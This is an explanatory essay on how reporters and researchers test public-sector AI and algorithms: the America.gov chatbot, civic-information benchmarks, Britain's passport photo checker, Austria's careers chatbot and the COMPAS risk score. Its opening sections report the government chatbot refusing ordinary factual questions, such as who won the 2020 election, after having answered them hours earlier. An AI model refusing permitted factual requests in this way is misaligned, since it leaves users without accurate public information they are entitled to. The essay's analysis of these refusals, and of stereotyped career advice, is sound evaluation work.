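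On Wednesday the chatbot was again refusing some questions. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale got accurate answers on Tuesday about the 2020 election and about whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history. On Wednesday the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer either question. The news agency AFP reported in The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that the chatbot refused a question about election fraud that day but fully answered one about inflation. AFP had asked about the "worst inflation" ever under Biden, a slightly different question from Dale's, so the wording, the time of day or chance could explain the different results.

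The correct result was easy to find because the National Archives publishes the certified count of 306 electoral votes to 232. The reporters had no complaint about Tuesday morning's answers on the election, but they documented a government service refusing to state a fact it had stated a few hours before.

### The same question in different places

*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026), published by Axios, provides the most useful comparison. At about 9:15am on a Wednesday, Lotz asked the chatbot who won the 2020 election, and it replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." It also refused to answer questions about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey asked the same questions and also got refusals, but a colleague in north-west Arkansas, using the same browser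 as the editor, got the answer that Biden had won. Another colleague, in Jacksonville, Florida, got different responses when asking who won and when asking what federal sources say about who won. By the time Axios published the article, at about 4:45pm, the chatbot was answering all three of Lotz's questions.

The newsroom's test was sensible for a day's work, and it established that people were getting different responses on the same day, but it can't show that location mattered. If the chatbot refused half the time at random, four people asking once each would get mixed results seven times in eight. The colleagues also asked at different times and in different browser settings, and one of them changed the wording.

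The White House didn't explain any of it. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reported on Tuesday afternoon that the White House had sent CNN an unsigned email that day, so the email can't have been a comment on Wednesday's refusals. The White House told Axios in nearly the same words that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give people accurate federal information. An update could mean new web pages, a new model or a new rule against discussing elections. Axios also asked the General Services Administration, a federal agency, about the chatbot's guardrails, but the agency did not immediately reply. Lotz asked the chatbot itself, which answered that it could not share its internal instructions. A fuller answer would have been weak evidence, because language models can make up the instructions they report.

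### Five explanations

Lotz asked people who know such systems what could explain the puzzle. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, offered several harmless explanations. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, thought that probability could explain it, but that the guardrails could also be pushing the output towards what the president or his party wants. Each explanation would produce a different pattern of results in a planned test.

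| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Fit with the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the instructions | Refusals jump at one moment, in every location and across a whole topic, and last until the next change | Good for Tuesday's sudden refusals. Wednesday's mixed results would need a partial rollout or leftover stored answers |
| Chance near a refusal threshold | The same wording gets refusals at a steady rate all day and everywhere, and clear-cut questions never do | Good for the colleagues' mixed results, poor for several questions switching together |
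| Two models, Gemini and Grok | Answers come in two styles, and most refusals come from one of the models | Possible, but the reports don't compare styles |
| Stored answers (a cache) | Identical replies, word for word, for up to two hours, then perhaps a different one | Could prolong a refusal but not cause the first one |
| Wording | Each phrasing gets its own consistent result at any time and place | Good for Jacksonville, poor for questions whose result later reversed |

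Under the threshold explanation, a question near the borderline of a rule could be answered one time and refused the next, even if no one changed the system. Suppose the instructions include a rule against political commentary. "Who won the 2020 election?" asks for an official record, but it is also politically charged. The first few words the model happens to generate largely determine the rest of the answer. If it begins with "I do not", a refusal will follow, and if it begins with Biden's name, the user gets the result.

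Lotz's three questions are some evidence against that, because the chatbot refused all three in the morning and answered them in the afternoon. If a question has a fixed refusal rate r, the chance of a refusal followed by an answer is r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4. For three independent questions, the chance is at most 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or one in 64. So a shared cause looks more likely than three independent chance results. That cause might have been an edited instruction or the choice of model. If all the questions in a session go to the same model, and only one of the models refuses them, the chance of this pattern is as high as one in four. I wouldn't rely heavily on the one in 64 figure in any case, because many people were testing the chatbot that day and reporters write up the striking results.

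More than one of these explanations can apply at once. According to America.gov, it may store some answers for up to two hours. If the chatbot refused a borderline question once by chance and stored that refusal, everyone who typed the same words in the next two hours might get it, which would look like a new policy. Storing answers also makes repeat tests less reliable. If New York's chatbot had done this, the ten matching replies that The Markup's staff got about housing vouchers could have been one reply served ten times.

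Even so, it seems more likely than not that someone deliberately changed the chatbot at least once on Tuesday. It first answered several newsrooms' questions on subjects from farm bankruptcies to presidential salaries, then within hours began refusing questions on a number of subjects. Such a change would be version drift. It is less clear who made it. Fortune ran the Associated Press report under a headline stating that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, though the reporters had documented only that the answers changed. Legum also attributes the refusals to the administration without giving evidence of how they came about. AFP more carefully reported that it was unclear whether anyone had adjusted the settings.

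### A test to tell them apart

A small team could have narrowed this down in a week. It would choose three disputed facts, such as the 2020 election result, write two fixed wordings for each, and add one nonpolitical control question, perhaps how to replace a Social Security card. If the control also failed, an overloaded website would probably be the cause. Testers in three states would submit all seven questions at the same minute, each in a fresh session, and repeat the round every three hours so that stored answers would expire between rounds. Five days of testing would produce 840 logged replies.

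Three-hour gaps make the test slow. Twenty replies to one wording from one place would take 57 hours, and the operator might edit the system several times in that period. In each round, the testers would therefore also submit 20 trivial variants of one question, adding a "please" or moving a comma, to force the chatbot to write new replies. They would submit the original wording twice, a few minutes apart. If the repeat came back identical to the last comma while the variants differed from one another, a cache would be the obvious explanation. (A cache that matches questions by meaning would defeat this trick, and then only the long gaps would help.)

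The refusal rates would help most in telling the remaining explanations apart. If the true rate stayed at 50%, a round with 18 or more refusals out of 20 would occur about once in 5,000 rounds. So if refusals rose from two in one round to 18 in the next in all three states, that would practically rule out random variation around a constant rate. A steady eight to twelve refusals per round would suggest that the question was borderline. If one wording always got an answer and the other never did, the wording would be responsible.

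Separating the two models would be harder. The testers could follow each political question with a harmless one in the same session and check whether the sessions with refusals had a recognisable style. That works only if each session stays with one model, and outsiders don't know whether it does. The test also couldn't distinguish an edited system prompt from a new filter in front of the model or an update by Google, since each could cause the same sudden jump.

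A jump wouldn't reveal anyone's intent. An aide might have ordered the change to spare the president embarrassment, or an engineer might have applied a broad ban on election talk, which a cautious agency could want under any president. An investigator could learn a little more by asking the chatbot who won in 2016 and who won in 2020, in the same words and at the same minute. If it named Trump as the winner in 2016 but kept refusing to name Biden for 2020, a broad ban would be a much less likely explanation. It would still be possible, because people argue far more about the 2020 result and a model might treat it as more political without being told to. To settle the question, an investigator would need the dated versions of the instructions and the messages of the people who changed them.

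Nobody seems to have published a similar test in the two months since, and neither the White House nor the General Services Administration seems to have explained the refusals. The largest early test covered health instead. On 30 September Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, reported asking the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found both right and wrong answers.

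The refusals probably did little direct harm to each user, since anyone can look up the 2020 result in seconds. The larger worry is that a government might withhold official facts because they embarrass its leader, and the harm formula is poorly suited to measuring that. Using the formula also requires the number of people who asked, which the reports don't give. Ordinary questions may matter more to most users, especially once the version planned for early 2027 lets people complete forms and applications such as Medicare enrolment. Two days of election questions are little help in judging how well the chatbot would handle those.

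### What thousands of questions add

Researchers have written large question sets about this kind of everyday information. The Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery test, published in February 2026, has 22,066 questions drawn from the British government's website. Majithia and colleagues covered every subject area on the site and attached a persona to each question to represent different kinds of people. They deferred prompts that draw on a web search to later work.

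The size of a test matters most for finding rare, serious errors. If 2% of a chatbot's answers were badly wrong, a test of 37 questions would have a 47% chance of including none of them. A test of 22,066 questions would include about 440, enough to sort by topic and look for a common cause. Even a large test can have wrong answers in its key, and Majithia and colleagues plan to rebuild their test set periodically because official guidance changes.

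The models in that test almost never declined to answer, whereas the America.gov chatbot declined too often. A reporter who had read only that study would have checked the chatbot for confident mistakes rather than refusals.

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could search the web. Three specialists picked 576 official pages from the United States, Canada and Australia, divided equally among three levels of government (federal, state or provincial, and local) and among four subjects (health, social protection, public safety and the economy). A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from the pages. Two researchers each checked all 4,354 questions and kept 4,097. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scored only if it picked all the correct options and no others.

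| Who answered | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Five people with a search engine and unlimited time (150 questions) | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten models | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest | 45.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% on the 150 questions that the people answered, so an easier sample doesn't explain the gap. But the five people were volunteers from the researchers' circles who took as long as they liked, and most people looking up a benefit rule are less thorough. The scoring was also strict, giving no credit to a model that found two of three eligibility conditions, so a score of 78.3% doesn't mean that 22% of the model's advice would mislead someone.

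With this many questions, the margin of error on the best score is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 13 points for the same score on 37 questions. The larger sample let Liu and colleagues detect that average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, a gap that a newsroom's spot check would almost certainly miss. They suspect the gap exists because models are trained on less local material.

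They also looked for the causes of wrong answers by asking each failed question again with search turned off and the official page behind the question provided. If the model was still wrong, they counted it as a comprehension failure. These made up only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failed questions. Otherwise, they checked the search log. On average, the model hadn't searched in 34.5% of failures and had searched without finding the page in another 37.6%. In the rest, it had found the page but still answered wrongly.

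This method probably overstates the importance of search. A second attempt can succeed by luck, and answering from the one page that contains the answer is much easier than answering from ten search results. The chatbot may also have found the same rule on a different official page and misread it, which the method would count as a failed search. Still, a share as large as 72.1% suggests that improving the search would often help more than improving the model.

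Outsiders could not run this diagnosis on America.gov. Liu and colleagues ran the models themselves, so they could turn off search, supply a page and read the logs. The reporters were testing the government's real chatbot and could do none of these things.

### From general assistants to a government's own chatbot

In the CIVI study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.4%. Both used a single search provider, on the open web, under the researchers' instructions. America.gov also uses Gemini, but it has its own instructions and guardrails, draws on official sources, stores some answers and also uses Grok, so neither score should be read as an estimate for the official chatbot. It might do better because it has fewer bad pages to choose from, or worse if it uses a cheaper model or refuses too many questions.

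*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a system's sources can affect what a tester finds. The University of Iceland runs a government-funded service that answers questions about the European Union. Before a referendum in August 2026, the researchers had its Gemini-based system answer the same 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of expert articles and once from the open web. Experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, mostly as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles far less often, and only for being out of date, because nobody had updated them since 2013. But when limited to the archive, the system often declined to answer because the information wasn't there.

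The researchers also gave the web version a list of trusted sites and told it to prefer them, but the share of citations going to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. So even if someone leaked America.gov's system prompt, and it contained an instruction to avoid politics, a tester would still have to measure how often the chatbot followed it.

The better approach is to put a large question set to the official chatbot. CIVI's questions are public, and about 450 of them concern US federal services. Testers could enter these into America.gov in fresh sessions to get an accuracy score with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Repeating the test every month would show whether answers on matters such as benefits and deadlines change as the chatbot is updated. The testers would first need to rewrite the questions, which are multiple choice with eight options, to match how people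 ask about subjects like Medicare. They would also have to add election questions, since Liu and colleagues left out common knowledge. They should keep some new questions private, because an agency could tune its chatbot to a published set.

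## Britain's passport photo checker and Austria's careers chatbot

The tests of the New York and America.gov chatbots depended on questions with a known right answer. Many public services give outputs that have no single right answer, such as advice on what to study, but a tester can still use a paired test to check whether they treat women and men alike. The tester submits two inputs that differ in only one trait. If the outputs differ by more than chance can explain, the trait caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

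Testers can sometimes make a pair of texts just by replacing "man" with "woman". Photographs are harder to pair because changing only a person's skin colour requires editing the image. When the BBC tested Britain's passport photo checker in 2020, it compared groups of different people, which only approximates a paired test.

### A thousand politicians

People applying online for a British passport upload a photo, and software checks it for problems such as a tilted head or an open mouth. The Home Office introduced the software in 2016, after its own research had found that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photo. The department disclosed this in a reply to a freedom of information request, quoted in BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*, and said that "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy". Bailiwick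 Express reported that the software mistook the lips of Joshua Bada, a Black man, for an open mouth, and that he had to type the explanation "My mouth is closed, I just have big lips."

The BBC then measured the problem by running more than 1,000 photographs of politicians through the checker. PetaPixel's *UK Passport Photo Checker Shows Bias Against Dark-Skinned Women* (2020) gives the share of photos that the checker rated as poor quality.

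| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22% | 14% |
| Men | 15% | 9% |

According to PetaPixel, the BBC based its test on Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. That study sorted parliamentarians' faces into the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, then merged these into "darker" and "lighter". PetaPixel doesn't describe how the BBC assigned skin colours, but the BBC apparently also used more than two categories. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistical Excellence in Journalism Awards 2021 winners* (2021), which gave the investigation a prize, reports that women with the darkest skin were four times more likely to fail than women with the lightest. The failure rates for the two broad groups of women differ by a factor of only 1.6. If the failure rate rose with each darker shade,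 that would be good evidence that skin colour matters, though the darkest and lightest groups must be smaller and their rates less certain.

### How certain the gap is

The margin of error depends on how many photos were in each group, which neither PetaPixel nor the trade publication Biometric Update reports. A rough estimate is still possible. For two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95% margin on the gap is

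1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This table assumes 250 photos in each of the four groups.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men | 13 | ±6.2 |
| Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women | 8 | ±6.7 |
| Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men | 6 | ±5.7 |
| Darker and lighter skin, average of both sexes | 7 | ±4.4 |

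On that assumption, chance is unlikely to explain any of the gaps, but two of them only just exceed their margins. If the BBC had only 100 darker-skinned women and 300 people in each of the other groups, the margin on the gap between the two groups of women would grow to ±9.0, and chance could explain that gap. The average gap across both sexes would still exceed its margin of ±5.2. The finding that darker skin raised the failure rate is therefore better supported than the figure for women alone.

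True pairs would have given a more precise result. Suppose testers edited 250 photos to make a darker and a lighter version of each, and 25 photos failed in both versions, 30 only in the darker one and 10 only in the lighter one. The failure rates would again be 22% and 14%, but the margin of error would shrink from ±6.7 to ±4.9 percentage points, because a blurred photo would fail in both versions and no longer add noise to the comparison. But the checker might react to traces of the editing.

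### Portraits and passport photos

These margins account only for chance, and politicians' portraits differ from the photos applicants take at home. Professional portraits are usually well lit, which should help them pass, but politicians often smile in them, and the rules require a neutral expression. The 22% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dark-skinned women who got a warning when they applied.

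The gap between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves, but only if the portraits were equally good in each group, which they may not have been. The politicians in Gender Shades came from three African and three Nordic countries, so skin colour was closely tied to which parliament the picture came from. If the BBC's photos had a similar mix, dim lighting in one parliament's portraits could account for part of the gap. Comparing darker and lighter faces within a single parliament would have been a useful check.

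A warning is a mistake only if the photo meets the rules. To get a false positive rate, someone would have to judge every photo without knowing the checker's result, then calculate the share of acceptable photos that drew warnings. Which error rates should be equal is a separate question, one fiercely disputed over the COMPAS risk score in Florida. PetaPixel describes a student, Elaine Owusu, who got the same open-mouth message as Bada although her mouth was plainly closed. Two such cases can't establish a rate, but together with the Home Office's own research they make it hard to blame the whole gap on bad photos.

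### What a warning costs

Biometric Update's *A year later and UK passport biometric face scan system still favors white males* reports that the government told the BBC nine million people had used the service and that it was improving. That figure doesn't show how many people got a wrong warning or who they were. The government also declined to name the company that supplied the checker.

The better defence is that the checker only warns applicants and doesn't reject their photos. Parallel Parliament's *Passports* (2024), a copy of a ministerial answer from January of that year, says applicants can override the check and a person then assesses the photo. Under HM Passport Office's *Photo standards (accessible)* (2026), the applicant must explain why the photo should count, and the examiner sees that explanation on screen beside the picture. The examiner can still reject the photo, but must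 accept a relaxed mouth with slightly open lips as long as the face isn't distorted, so a photo like Owusu's should get through.

Applicants who override a warning are still at a disadvantage. Under the same guidance, a photo that passes the automatic check normally needs no further examination, while an override creates a task for an examiner. People in a group that gets more false warnings therefore have to justify their photos more often and face a human check that others skip. Some applicants will give up on a good photo. A critic quoted by Adams on the technology site Digit thought users might hesitate to override because the website warned of problems if a photo didn't meet the standards. The service also advises applicants that photos from a shop or booth are more likely to pass, so a false warning may lead someone to pay for a new set. Owusu objected to the principle, saying, "I shouldn't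 have to celebrate overriding a system that wasn't built for me."

The BBC's figures imply 80 more warnings per 1,000 darker-skinned women than per 1,000 lighter-skinned women. The test couldn't show what happened after a warning. To measure the harm, an investigator would need to know how many people in each group retook the photo, how many overrode the warning and how many of the overrides an examiner accepted. The Passport Office handles the applications and could at least count the overrides.

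The checker is still in use. Parallel Parliament also carries a February 2024 question about whether the government would review the algorithm for ethnic diversity. The minister replied that extensive testing had "optimised" it and that the office would keep developing it as the technology improved. Parallel Parliament's *Passports* (2025) has a similar answer about religious headwear, which says about seven million people apply online each year. None of these answers includes a failure rate for any group. The BBC's percentages are for the 2020 software, and the most direct way to find out whether the gap has closed would be to submit the same photos again.

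### The Berufsinfomat

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, launched a careers chatbot called the Berufsinfomat in January 2024. It combines ChatGPT with the agency's own information on jobs and training. Previdelli (2024), in *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers*, reported that the agency expected 15,000 enquiries a month in the first year and put the cost at €300,000. According to a minister's reply published by the Austrian Parliament, €275,160 had been billed by the end of 2023. The chatbot's page warned users that "surprising or incorrect answers are possible".

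Complaints about the Austrian chatbot came within days. The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024) records that the chatbot recommended science programmes to men and humanities to women, and that the agency acknowledged the problem. The entry, a machine-written summary of the news coverage, omits the prompts and the number of attempts, so it can't establish that the men and women had otherwise identical profiles.

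A question to the minister, also published by the Austrian Parliament, has more specific examples. The chatbot suggested "creative professions" to a gay man who had given no interests or work history. It also said HIV-positive people should look for an employer willing to make adjustments, such as assistive technology and accessible workplaces.

A tester can tell that the HIV advice is bad without comparing it with other answers, because having HIV doesn't ordinarily mean that someone needs assistive technology. The advice to the gay man is harder to judge, because creative work is a reasonable suggestion for some people and the chatbot might have offered it to anyone who described no interests. To show stereotyping, a tester would have to enter the same profile without the man's sexuality and get different advice.

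Thomas Mader, who leads the agency's careers information work, gave its explanation in an interview the AMS published in June 2026. He said the developers had built the chatbot to answer mainly from the agency's own databases, but couldn't entirely stop the model from drawing on its general knowledge, which included stereotypes about who does which job. He also said the agency had never wanted to use AI for advice on law or benefits. His account of the cause is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it.

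The OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025) lists only one major update up to July 2025, a redesign with changes to reduce gender bias, and gives no before-and-after measurements. According to another ministerial answer published by the Austrian Parliament, the agency decides on content and procedures for dealing with bias case by case. Mader described monthly content meetings and a systematic review of negative feedback.

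User feedback is a weak way to find this kind of fault. A young woman who gets a list of humanities degrees may think it sensible. She can't tell from it that the chatbot would have suggested an engineering school to her brother, and neither can staff who read her conversation. Staff, or anyone else with a web browser, could find the difference by running paired tests.

### Why one pair of answers is not enough

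A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so a man and a woman can get different answers even if their sex has no effect on the output. If a chatbot suggests a technical field half the time regardless of sex, a tester who asks once as a man and once as a woman has a one in four chance of seeing a technical field only for the man. If 20 people each try one pair, the chance that at least one of them gets this result is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%, and those who get it are the most likely to post a screenshot.

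Testers can better distinguish a real difference from chance by asking each question many times. If the chatbot suggests a technical field in 60 of 100 answers to the man and 40 of 100 to the woman, the gap is 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about ±14, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With 12 of 20 answers and 8 of 20, the gap is the same but the margin is about ±30, so chance could easily explain it.

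Even 200 answers about one school leaver who likes maths show only how the chatbot treats that school leaver. To support a claim about women and men in general, the tester should spread the questions over many profiles, such as 50 profiles with two repeats of each version. Someone who can't see the sex in the prompt should sort the suggestions into technical and other fields, using categories fixed in advance. Testing the photo checker required many faces for a similar reason, but it may not require many repeats. Uploading a few photos twice would show whether the results vary.

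Stating a person's sex can also change which topics an answer covers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study in which adding a gender to a prompt led ChatGPT to mention fairness and equality, which its replies to neutral prompts did not. The detail may act as a hint about what the user wants to discuss. Testers could add a third version of each profile, with no sex stated, to see whether the answer for women, the answer for men or both had changed. This version would also be closer to how some people use the service, since not everyone states their sex when asking about careers. In German, though, users may reveal it anyway, because many nouns for people, such as the words for pupil, have male and female forms.

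A real difference between two answers isn't always unfair, either. A scheme that helps women enter technical trades could properly appear only in the answer given to a woman, so the tester has to read the answers as well as count them.

### Newer tests

TNW (2025) reported a paired test of the salary advice that commercial chatbots give men and women. In one pair, prompts that differed by two letters produced recommended salaries $120,000 a year apart. The pattern across fields is more informative than that one pair. The gaps were largest in law and medicine, while the advice in the social sciences was nearly identical for men and women. The chatbots were not government systems, but a public agency that builds on a commercial model, as Austria's did, could end up giving similarly unequal advice.

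The newer evidence on British government systems comes from comparing groups of people. Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked Home Office report from April 2025 on seven algorithms that estimate a person's age from their face. In the report, the department's own tests showed bias against sub-Saharan Africans. Lighthouse also analysed benchmark data from the US standards institute NIST for one supplier's system, and found substantial error rates and gaps between groups. The Home Office's tests used 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits, and only about 500 people in the data had photos taken when officials first encountered them. The sample was far larger than the BBC's, but it raises the same doubt as the politicians' portraits, because a tidy visa photo may look quite unlike a picture of an exhausted asylum seeker. An error in estimating age could also do far more damage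 than a mistaken passport warning, because it could lead officials to treat a child as an adult.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe another system, whose bias police forces already knew about. The software compares a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photos and is more likely to suggest wrong matches for women and Black people. Police forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects and successfully lobbied to use the biased one.

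## The COMPAS risk score in Florida

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It belongs to the company Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, had no way to submit anything to COMPAS, whereas the BBC could put photographs through the passport checker. ProPublica reported that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Shortly before ProPublica published its story in May 2016, Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included education and employment, but the company kept the calculations secret.

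The reporters therefore collected the scores of real defendants and looked up whether police later arrested them again. This method doesn't require the company's cooperation. It also avoids a weakness of the chatbot tests, in which testers have to guess whether their inputs resemble real ones.

### From scores to arrests

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters collected and checked the data. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the Broward County Sheriff's Office handed over the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of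 400 cases, 3.75% had errors.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new offence within two years. ProPublica counted a new arrest in that period as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because the COMPAS guide says supervision agencies take more interest in those scores.

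| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

Among Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. Among defendants with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. The gap in false positive rates is 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

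Some critics thought a medium score shouldn't count as a prediction of reoffending. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap was smaller in percentage points, but the rate for Black defendants was now about three times as high.

ProPublica also used a statistical model to compare defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history who had the same outcome over the two years. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. This doesn't show that COMPAS used race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, that such tools leave out race but typically include age, and that Black defendants tend to be younger. ProPublica's model adjusted for age but not for education or employment, which could account for some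 of the remaining difference. A tester with access to COMPAS could have changed one answer at a time to see which answers affected the score.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. Police rearrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score, a difference about as large as its margin of error. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity and finds that COMPAS roughly satisfies it, both at ProPublica's cutoff and at higher ones. ProPublica had published the same percentages, so the dispute was mostly about which measure of fairness mattered.

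Both measures are reasonable. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to mark him as dangerous anyway. In Broward County, the likelihood of that error depended heavily on race.

COMPAS did less well by Northpointe's standard when ProPublica compared men and women. Among people with a high score, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who read the scores the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County didn't use.

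### Why both findings hold

Chouldechova connects the two findings with a formula:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who got a medium or high score.
- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group whom police arrested again.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a medium or high score whom police arrested again.
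- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had got a low score.

The formula is easiest to follow with a group of 1,000 people. Police arrest 1,000 × p of them again, and the tool correctly flags 1,000 × p × (1−FNR) of those. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the 1,000 × (1−p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate. The formula involves only counting, so it holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes.

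These are the results with the published figures:

Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72 = 0.44

White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.41/0.59 × 0.52 = 0.23

The false positive rate for Black defendants is 45%, about 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates of reoffending contributes a factor of 1.63, and the tool's lower rate of missed reoffenders among Black defendants contributes 1.38. The third factor, 0.85, lowers the ratio because a slightly larger share of the Black defendants it flagged went on to reoffend.

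If the predictive values are equal and the base rates differ, the two groups can't have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless every flag is correct. In practice, some flags are wrong, so a county has to choose between unequal predictive values and unequal error rates.

The two obvious ways to equalize the false positive rates for Black and white defendants both have serious drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS kept the predictive value at 59% for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. If both groups instead had the error rates of white defendants, the formula implies that 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. The tool would then look biased against white defendants on Northpointe's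 measure.

A county could also set a different cutoff for each race, but it would then label two people with identical scores differently because of their race. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to accept some difference in predictive value, because even a small difference gives much more room to adjust the error rates. Anyone who compares groups in a welfare fraud model, as testers did in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, faces the same choice.

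The choice should depend partly on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which everyone above the cutoff gets a harsher penalty. Among people who won't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a medium or high score meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who won't reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who won't. A false positive could be a benefit if the score instead led to a place on a job training scheme.

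False positive rates also have a weakness, because they depend on whom police arrest. If Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, and all of them had got low scores and stayed out of trouble, the Black false positive rate would have dropped from 45% to 29%. The tool would have looked much fairer, even though the 805 people it had wrongly flagged would have had the same scores. This is a good reason not to judge a tool by this rate alone, but those 805 people would still have had a real complaint if judges detained them because of their scores.

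### A mistake in ProPublica's data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reported a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year sample. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept those people if they had a new arrest but dropped them if they didn't. The sample therefore included 998 extra reoffenders, which raised the overall base rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%.

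| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

ProPublica's main finding still held despite the mistake. The false positive rate is based only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake didn't affect them. The false negative rate hardly changed because the extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the others.

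The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's case. The difference in predictive value between the two groups grows from four points to six, which chance would not easily explain. A medium or high score was a somewhat better predictor of a new arrest for Black defendants. It was also a weaker predictor overall than either side had thought, since 48% of the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest.

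Northpointe had used ProPublica's data in its rebuttal and missed the mistake too. Barenstein could find it only because ProPublica had put the data online.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had used different samples for different calculations. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that one of its statistical models allows for different lengths of follow-up and so could include people with less than two years of records, while the other calculations needed the full two years. The explanation is sound in principle, but ProPublica had not applied the two-year rule correctly.

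### Arrests and crimes

Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, a deeper problem that none of these corrections addresses. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the 805 Black and 349 white defendants counted as false positives may have committed crimes without being arrested for them.

This matters more because police are not equally likely to catch offenders of both races. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police go looking for. The paper shows that the chance of arrest for violent crime also varies with the offender's race, although some researchers had considered those arrests a safer measure of offending.

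*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds a gap of 12% to 19%, depending on the method, in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data. The paper treats this as a strong sign of bias in arrests, but not as proof. That caution is right, because people who look similar in court records can differ in ways the records don't show.

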